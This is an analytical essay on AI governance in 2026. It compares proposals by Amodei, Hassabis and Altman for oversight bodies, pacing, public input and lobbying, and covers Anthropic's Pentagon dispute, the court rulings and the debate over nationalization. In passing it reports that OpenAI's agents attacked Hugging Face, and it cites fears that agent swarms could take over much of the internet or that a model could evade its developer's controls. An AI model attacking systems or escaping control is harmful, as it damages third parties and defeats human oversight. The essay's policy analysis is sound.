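Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, as his example of oversight. The plan in his June essay would require outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

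Hassabis preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that companies at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

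Altman's model for international AI oversight was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to police civilian nuclear energy. Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026) reports that he raised the idea at a summit in February. In July he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

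| | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The US government, using outside test results | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives, under federal oversight | Government representatives, independent experts and others |
| Who pays? | Left open in June; the draft bill of October let companies pay their evaluators | Mostly the industry | No funder named in reports of the plan; member states fund the IAEA |
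| Who can say no? | The government, from the start | Nobody at first; later the body could keep a model off the US market | The forum could withhold access from those who break the rules |

Amodei's agency has the clearest power to refuse, but it would also need to know when to refuse. The FAA could ground any airliner, yet it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which then crashed twice and killed 346 people. The gap in expertise between AI companies and their regulators is even wider, and the companies can pay far higher salaries.

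Hassabis argues that industry money is necessary to hire excellent researchers and pay for large-scale tests. The comparison with FINRA is weak here because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If they all paid equal fees, one firm's withdrawal would cut FINRA's budget by about 0.03%. There are roughly five frontier AI companies, so one withdrawal would cut an equivalent AI body's budget by 20%. A fee fixed by law would remove most of the leverage that companies gain from being able to withdraw, but Hassabis wants to start with a voluntary arrangement.

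His plan was popular with the companies it would regulate. Altman, Nadella and Musk praised it, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations write that within days the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template. The plan may have caught on because it is good, or because it would require so little of anyone in its first months.

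Altman's forum would have more power over countries than over companies. A government that wanted access to the best models would have a strong reason to follow the rules, but OpenAI already has its own models, so the forum could restrain it only if governments closed their markets to it. The forum's inspectors would also have a harder job than the IAEA's, because centrifuges can be counted but inspectors cannot easily see what a company is training in a data center. OpenAI told reporters that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. That board coordinates financial regulators, and its recommendations have no legal force. Analysts at Brookings urged the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if it could enforce the standards.

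*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for all such plans. Under this test, control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time, and who are held accountable if they don't. A power to stop something counts only once somebody has used it or tested it in front of observers, so even Amodei's agency would fail the test until that happened.

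### Pacing the frontier

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI's employees forced their board to back down in 2023, but one company's staff cannot slow down an industry, which is probably why these employees wrote to a government.

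Amodei took up their phrase about six weeks later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He said a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

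Dario Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Altman made the same commitment, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work.

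The step they could take alone, embedding evaluators, does not slow anything down. An evaluator can report that a company is cutting corners but cannot make it stop. Amodei needs legislation for that, and he outlined some in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

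A fixed wait would matter more as AI research got faster. If a company needs six months to build each new generation, a 90-day wait reduces its output from two generations a year to about 1.3. If AI cuts the building time to a week, the same wait reduces its output from 52 generations a year to fewer than four. The company would still have an incentive to argue that each new model was not "much stronger" than the last, so somebody outside it would have to decide whether it was.

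Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not be the one to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. He replies that banks put up with supervisors only because governments require them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If it pays evaluators that much, they depend on it for their income. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside its employees, they will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares them to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who approved Enron's books while Enron was one of their most valuable clients.

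Amodei can answer that he also asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and that Anthropic went first because it could. There is some precedent for this, since Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and only later became law. But neither reply solves the problem of the salaries. Much of that problem would be solved if all frontier companies paid a levy to a public body that hired the evaluators. Banning evaluators from working for a company for a few years after evaluating it would also help.

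### Asking the public how a model should behave

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let members of the public help write the rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to write a "constitution", meaning the principles it uses to train a model. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's.

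The organizers merged similar ideas, kept those with broad support, and turned them into principles. About half of these principles matched ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

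This is better evidence than most consultations produce, because the researchers could compare the public's model with the company's and found that it was no less capable. But the public's model was an experiment, and when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, the change it reported from the exercise was one added principle, on respect for disability rights.

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to guide AI. The teams built prototypes, which did not set any rules for ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank different answers to contentious questions and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the two largely agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec and postponed or rejected other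 changes.

A thousand people is enough for a national poll, with a margin of error of about three percentage points if the sample is random. But these experiments were limited because the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers. They asked how a chatbot should talk about a sensitive subject, but not whether to train a more dangerous model or who should profit from it. Altman said in 2023 that he eventually wanted OpenAI's board to include all of humanity, but asking a thousand people to comment on the Model Spec gives the public only a small say in the product and doesn't let them choose the board.

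A company could make public input more than advice by promising in advance to adopt any change that, say, 70% of a random sample supported, unless it published a specific safety reason for refusing. Outsiders could then see when it broke the promise.

### Access in "Our principles"

Altman put "Democratization" first among the five principles he published for OpenAI in April 2026. He used the word in two of the four senses. He wanted to give everyone access to AI, and he also wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions so that they were "not just made by AI labs".

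He wrote much more about access. He said OpenAI's goal was to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and two more of the principles, "Empowerment" and "Universal prosperity", describe what people could do with it and how cheap computing would help them. Only one sentence covers democratic decisions. He did not name any decision that OpenAI would leave to a government or the public, and the word "just" allows the labs to keep making some of the key decisions themselves.

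Access gives people some power. A tenant with a good AI model can understand her lease and write a better letter to her landlord, and a small business can do work that used to need a law firm. But access gives them no control over what OpenAI builds next, and OpenAI could reduce that access later. Altman wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles, but did not offer anyone outside it a say in those changes.

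Some readers thought the principles replaced the 2018 Charter. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift away from long-term safety and toward economic benefits and the distribution of power, but does not report that OpenAI withdrew the Charter. Altman did not mention the Charter, and the new text has no equivalent of its promise to help a safer project that came close to AGI first. He wrote only that OpenAI expected to "collaborate" at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This left it unclear whether OpenAI still considered itself bound by the earlier promise.

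### Keeping democracies ahead

In July 2024 Altman warned that authoritarian governments would use AI to keep power at home and threaten other countries, and called for a US-led coalition to stay ahead of them, according to Fortune (2024). He wanted better security, many more data centers, export controls, and international norms for AI development, three of which would also help an American AI company.

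Amodei goes further, and in his June essay he compared a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and defend one another. At the G7 he urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Members of his proposed coalition would also have to reject AI-powered repression, so his plan for giving democracies a lead over autocracies would also limit how democracies use AI.

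That condition is important because a lead protects people only from foreign governments, and Amodei ranked democracies second among the actors who might abuse AI. The race also gives companies an argument against binding rules, since almost any safety requirement might slow them down. "Democratic AI" can therefore refer to a model that voters have no influence over, though this doesn't make the fear of China's government unreasonable.

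### What the companies lobbied for

If executives want elected governments to decide, their companies should usually support binding rules, or at least not try to stop legislatures from passing them. Amodei described Anthropic's positions on state laws himself. Much of the evidence on OpenAI's positions comes from *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by its policy chief, Lehane (2026), and from Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

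| Law | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Asked for changes; Amodei had "mixed feelings" | Opposed it |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Supported both | Later endorsed both as a basis for federal law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Supported it | Dropped its support for a bill shielding AI companies from liability, then endorsed SB 315 |
| Federal law | Proposed in June that the government be able to block releases | Proposed tests without a power to block |

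Anthropic has a better record on regulation than OpenAI, but not a perfect one. OpenAI moved toward supporting regulation in 2026, partly under pressure from employees who had complained about the Illinois liability bill. Its earlier conduct is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken SB 53 and of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to target critics.

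OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism": states pass similar laws, Congress copies them, and the federal law then overrides the states on frontier safety. A single national standard would be simpler to follow, and a model released in Ohio affects people in California too. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace them, which might leave little enforcement in the meantime.

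Executives and their companies also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. One of these, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rival Public First network, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million himself. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

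OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has never given money to a super PAC, that Brockman acts in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI does not direct Leading the Future. Transformer found reasons to doubt how separate they are. Lehane had advised on setting the group up, and the head of an affiliated organization wrote that he was funded by four entities, of which OpenAI was "just one", and that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that OpenAI had paid for any of it. The denial may well be true, but voters gain little from knowing that the company itself did not pay for a campaign when its president did and its policy chief helped design it. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees, who seem to have drawn a similar conclusion,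 gave more than $215,000 to a super PAC created partly to counter Brockman's.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats and got less than either side hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety, so each side could claim a partial victory. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That objection is practical, and his own principle that labs should not make the key decisions would support a stronger one.

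### Anthropic's leaked bill

Also in October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill would also override some state laws.

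This was much narrower than what Amodei had asked for in public. In June he wanted the government to be able to block models that posed "unacceptable" risks, and he listed four dangers. The draft left out automated research as a ground for blocking a model, although by September AI that builds AI was the first reason he gave for slowing down. The word "imminent" would also make it harder to block a model. Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but that stronger agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year. To block a model based on that forecast, a government lawyer would have to persuade a judge that a disaster 6 to 12 months away was imminent.

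*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than having no new law would. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that policymakers had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill, that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were too new. Newness is a fair reason for leaving out pacing, but automated research had already been in the June proposal. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that when a company circulates a bill, it is asking for what the bill contains.

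Hassabis and OpenAI, like Amodei, would test only the most powerful models, so the usual charge of regulatory capture, that strict rules would crush smaller rivals, has little support here. The leaked bill better fits another kind of capture, in which a company helps write a weak law that then displaces stronger ones. Karpf would keep companies from shaping the rules at all. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already use its existing powers far more aggressively.

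Legislators need technical advice that few people outside the companies can give, but they can take it in public. Within four days of Politico publishing Anthropic's draft bill, the company had promised to revise part of it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The principles Amodei published in November were considerably tougher. He had written in June that public concern about AI was "democratic accountability working as it should". In this case, accountability worked because somebody leaked the bill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each make leaks unnecessary by publishing every draft law on the day they send it to a legislator.

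## Nationalization and government control

Some people think the government should control AI companies itself, rather than leave them in charge and restrict what they may do. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". Altman has said that AGI might be better as a government project.

Governments can control a technology in several ways, and only public ownership is nationalization in the strict sense.

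| Kind of control | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | The government owns the company and appoints its leaders | Britain's takeover of the East India Company |
| State-run project | The government sets the goal, pays for the work and directs it, often through contractors | The Manhattan Project, for which the chemical company DuPont built and ran reactors for a profit of one dollar |
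| Equity stake | The government owns some of the shares | The US government's purchase of about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |
| Compulsion | The company stays private, but the law makes it supply the government | Orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| Ordinary contracting | The government buys on terms that both sides accept | Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 |

An equity stake doesn't necessarily bring control. The Intel shares came without a board seat, so the government profits if they rise but has little say in what Intel does. When a Japanese company bought US Steel in the same year, the government took a single "golden share" with no claim on the profits. The president can use it to veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share would be more useful than ordinary stock to someone worried about what an AI company trains.

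"Soft" nationalization means that the government compels a company by contract or law without owning it. Whether a contract amounts to compulsion depends on what the company would lose by refusing. A company that would lose only the government as a customer can treat refusal as a business decision, but one that would also lose every supplier and customer that deals with the government has more or less received an order. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon moved from the first situation toward the second in about a week.

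### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept that wording. Amodei refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from a later court opinion.

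The next day, Amodei told the journalist Jo Ling Kent that Anthropic was happy with 98% or 99% of what the military wanted to do (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

He objected that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can legally buy data about Americans from private firms, including their locations and political affiliations. Until recently the data was of little use because nobody could read it all, but AI could turn it into a profile of every citizen. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have prevented the surveillance that worried him.

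The only weapons he objected to were those that fire without any human involvement, unlike the partly autonomous ones in use in Ukraine. He said current models were too unreliable and might shoot civilians or their own side. He also asked who would be accountable if one person commanded 10 million drones, since drones can't use common sense as human soldiers can. He did not rule out such weapons forever, because America's adversaries might build them. Anthropic had offered to help develop prototypes in a controlled setting, but he said the Pentagon wanted no restrictions from the start.

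Kent asked why Americans should trust the head of a private company with these decisions. Amodei answered that a company may choose what it sells, that the Pentagon could buy from another company, and that Anthropic knew best what its models could do reliably. He agreed that Congress should decide in the long run and that arguments between a company and the Pentagon were "not tenable" as a permanent arrangement. But he said Congress was slow, so Anthropic had to "draw a line in the sand" in the meantime.

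He also said that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody in the military had ever encountered either limit. That makes the ultimatum seem unnecessary, but it also means the limits had not yet prevented anything.

### Two contradictory threats

One of the two penalties the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with was invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other work. It is doubtful that the act could force a developer to drop its terms of use or retrain a model, and no court had to decide because the government never invoked it against Anthropic.

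The other threat was to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which keeps a supplier's products out of military systems. Amodei said that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the government had only ever applied the label to companies from foreign adversaries, such as the Russian security firm Kaspersky. The two threats make little sense together, because the government would be labeling its products unsafe to use while invoking the Defense Production Act as though it could not do without the company.

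On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out at the Pentagon and elsewhere. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label the same day and claimed that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Amodei replied that the law covered only work on military contracts. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers later took a similar position in court. They said contractors could keep using Claude for their other customers, and that one of the designations would not stop them from using it as a general tool to write software for military systems.

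The difference mattered a great deal to Anthropic. The contract itself was worth about 0.05% of the company's $380 billion valuation, but Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, both have military contracts. If Hegseth's version had been the law, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and it is hard to see how a frontier company could survive losing both suppliers.

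### OpenAI's agreement

A few hours after Trump's order, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Earlier that week he had supported Anthropic's refusal. He told his staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", the layers of technical and human controls around a model. He also said the government would not force OpenAI to make a model perform a task it had refused (Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*).

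OpenAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its models "for all lawful purposes", a phrase Anthropic had rejected. In return, the contract cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, not aboard drones or aircraft, and its engineers would work alongside the military's. It planned to filter requests and refuse any that crossed its red lines.

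Outside lawyers and some of OpenAI's own staff doubted how much this added. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law. But he noted that the Pentagon can change its own policy on autonomous weapons at any time, and that nobody could assess the contract from the part OpenAI had published. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the extra restrictions "window dressing". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, who conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying commercial data, the gap Amodei had described.

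Mulligan's defense was that technical safeguards work better than contractual promises, and she has a point. A filter can block a request immediately, whereas a contract only helps once somebody notices a breach. She said Anthropic depended on promises because it had already removed some safeguards from its military models. But outsiders cannot check whether a filter works in a classified system. The cloud rule also has limits. It keeps a model off a drone that flies without a connection, but a connected drone could still take orders from a model running in a data center.

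The episode brought Anthropic some commercial benefits. Kahn reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, while people covered the sidewalk outside OpenAI's offices with hostile graffiti. Amodei could hardly have counted on this when he refused, so it isn't evidence that he acted cynically, but it does mean that the refusal hurt Anthropic less than it might have.

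### Altman's public question session

On Saturday, February 28, Altman took questions about the deal on X. He admitted that it "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", and said he had hurried to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the industry.

He said that many of the questions were really about whether the government should nationalize AI. He wrote that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added, "It doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory."

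Sam Altman was surprised that so many critics preferred the judgment of unelected technology executives to that of elected officials. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, he wrote that the "unelected leaders of private companies" should have less power than an elected government. He said he was "terrified" of a world in which "AI companies act like they have more power than the government", and would be equally terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

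Altman called the action against Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" (Semafor, *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*, 2026). He wanted the Pentagon to reverse the label and offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. This criticism carried some risk, since OpenAI had just become the Pentagon's supplier and Altman admitted he worried about receiving the same label one day. But OpenAI had also replaced its closest rival, and his objections did not delay the deal.

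Altman's deference to the government had limits. He said OpenAI would turn its models off if the Pentagon broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision. He also pledged that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if that became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". If he would refuse something Congress had legalized because of his own reading of the Constitution, he is claiming much the same right as Amodei. The two men disagreed less about whether a company may set limits than about how to enforce them and talk about them.

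Altman's remark about a government project was an opinion and did not commit him to anything. In 2015 he had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", but with a nonprofit in charge. If he still thinks the government would do the job better, he could say on what terms OpenAI would hand over its models and researchers.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth signed his formal determination on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the department had relied on two laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts.

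In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in full on August 27. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without first giving it a hearing. She reasoned in part that the government had not acted as if it truly feared sabotage. The department had kept negotiating right after applying the label, with an official writing that the two sides were "very close", and by August officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

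The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it declined to suspend the label, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). The judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict in order to prevent a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 they upheld the label by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the view that Claude's continued presence in military systems was a security risk.

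Both rulings could stand because they concerned different laws. The Pentagon could bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but it had broken the law in the other actions Anthropic challenged in San Francisco. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options after the September defeat. Neither side had won what it asked for in February, since Anthropic had kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer.

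The government's supporters are reasonably concerned that a program could refuse a task in the middle of a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, says the military faces "operational uncertainty" if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have let the contract end and written a ban on Claude into its contractors' agreements. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk. A company that openly states what it will not do can now receive the same label as one the government suspects of planting spyware. Other suppliers may decide it is safer not to state any limits.

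### Amodei on sole government control

Amodei questioned private control of AI despite his conflict with the government. On September 13 he told Kent on CBS's *Sunday Morning* that it had "always been very strange that this technology is being built by a private company". In a clip that Rupar (2026) posted, he said that "the government and the public needs to have a stake" and that this was why Anthropic had supported regulation. He seems to have used "stake" to mean a say in the decisions rather than shares. According to Bolt's summary of the interview, he preferred joint governance to sole government control.

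This position is consistent with what he said in February and in his June essay. Fortune (2026) reports that in August he pointed to the courts as an institution that can decentralize power. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic less than two weeks later. The position would also let him keep his job, while a chief executive who said that AGI should belong entirely to the state would have to explain why he had not offered to sell.

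### Hassabis's CERN for AGI

Hassabis has proposed a research center that no single government would own. In October 2023 he told The Guardian that he would like an international equivalent of CERN for AI safety research. By early 2025 he wanted a "CERN for AGI", in which countries would work together on the last and most dangerous steps of development. He would pair it with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a body like the United Nations to decide how the world should use the results.

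Twelve European governments founded CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. A similar laboratory for AGI would have rival scientists work in the same place, which would give them less reason to race, and no single president or chief executive could control it.

The comparison with CERN is weaker on money and secrecy. CERN spends very roughly $1.5 billion a year, so the $79 billion Anthropic raised in one share sale would fund it for about 50 years. CERN's founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A center that published how to build AGI would give the method to every government and company that wanted it, while one that kept its results secret would have to decide which countries to trust with them.

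The country in the lead has the least reason to join a shared AGI center, because it would be giving up an advantage. The United States, home to most of the frontier companies, would have to believe that a shared AGI was safer for it than an American one. Hassabis may have concluded that this was too much to ask for now, since the standards body he proposed in July 2026 was American and voluntary at first. Google could make the idea more credible by saying how many of its researchers and chips it would lend to such a center.

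### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed from its safety staff in 2024, predicted in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not executives wanted one. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence, because a start-up could not keep the technology from Chinese spies and nobody would accept a private chief executive in command of it. He expected the project to resemble the Pentagon's work with aircraft manufacturers, with the companies more or less volunteering and their leading researchers moving to a secure site.

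His deadline has not passed, but officials have stopped treating AI as an ordinary business, as he predicted. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In 2026 the government restricted access to frontier models and fought a company in court over the terms on which the military could use one.

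The rest of the forecast looks weaker. The Pentagon pushed out a leading developer after a disagreement, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected the government to bring such companies in. OpenAI valued its replacement deal at only a few million dollars. Anthropic then sold shares to the public, which would be odd for a company about to join a secret state project. His prediction is also hard to disprove, because a close enough relationship with contractors might count as "some form" of project. A stricter version would require the government to pay for most of the training of the best models and direct the research, neither of which it was doing as of December 2026.

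### The case for state control

Altman bases his argument for putting governments above companies on legitimacy. Voters can remove a president, but most people affected by a company's models have no vote in the company. This is a strong argument for letting elected officials set limits, but a weaker one for letting them run an AGI project, which might be too secret for voters to judge. Even as vice president, Harry Truman was not told that the Manhattan Project was building an atomic bomb, and he learned this only after he became president. People in other countries would have no vote over an American project.

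Aschenbrenner put more weight on security, because governments know how to vet staff, guard buildings and catch spies, and a rival that stole a model would gain the results of years of work almost immediately. But Soviet spies got into the government-run Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy of the American design. A government can also require military-grade security at a private company by contract or law, as it does with firms that build submarines.

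State control might also end the race between American companies. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and twelve months ahead of the nearest foreign project. It can spend only two months on extra safety work before losing its lead. If all the American companies merged, the joint project could spend up to twelve. But a foreign government might respond to an American state project by speeding up its own or trying harder to steal from the American one. A law that limited the pace of every American company would allow the same twelve months, and would keep several companies in place to notice one another's mistakes.

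### The case against it

Officials can abuse AI as executives can, and they also have police and armies. For this reason, Amodei ranked democratic governments above AI companies among the actors he feared. A state project would also outlast its founders, so anyone who trusts the current president with AGI has to trust the next one too, whoever wins. Defenders of state control can reply that constitutions, courts and elections exist to handle this problem, while companies have nothing comparable. This is fair if those institutions act quickly enough, but Judge Lin took six months to reach a final ruling on one label.

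Nationalization would also remove a check on the government. If the government had owned Anthropic in February, Hegseth could have ordered its staff to drop the two limits, and no company could have refused, sued or explained its position on television. Individual employees could still have resigned, but resignations matter less as AI does more of the work.

Critics of state control also doubt that governments are competent to build AGI. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello (Amodei). Civil service salaries are a small fraction of what a leading AI researcher earns. Still, the Manhattan Project delivered a working bomb in about three years, largely because it hired companies like DuPont for work they were good at. A government that took over a laboratory could offer the same people the same pay, but it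 could not easily make them stay. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was reinstated within days.

### Restraint or unelected power?

Kent raised the main objection to Anthropic's refusal by asking why an AI company should be different from Boeing, which builds aircraft for the military but does not tell it how to fly them. Amodei answered that generals understand aircraft, whereas AI is new and changes every few months. That justifies a developer in warning that its model is unreliable, but it is a weaker justification for the refusal over surveillance, which was a moral objection and would apply just as much if Claude did the job perfectly.

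Refusing to sell also differs from disobeying an order. Anthropic turned down a contract term. When the government punished it, Anthropic went to court and offered to keep supplying the military until a replacement was ready. If the government had invoked the Defense Production Act and a court had upheld the order, continuing to refuse would have been a much larger claim to power.

Whether a company's refusal restrains a government depends mostly on whether other companies will supply it. Amodei defended Anthropic's refusal by saying that the Pentagon could use another contractor, and within hours it did. He said officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back by six to twelve months, so Anthropic may have caused a delay, but it could not prevent either use. His defense slightly undermines itself, because the availability of other contractors makes a refusal easier to justify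 but also less effective.

The opposite, more worrying case came in 2022, when Ukraine asked Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service so that it could attack the Russian fleet off Crimea. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine had no other network, so one man in another country decided whether an elected government could carry out a military operation. He may have been right about the danger of escalation, but people who admire Amodei's refusal and dislike Musk's may be judging the person rather than the power he used.

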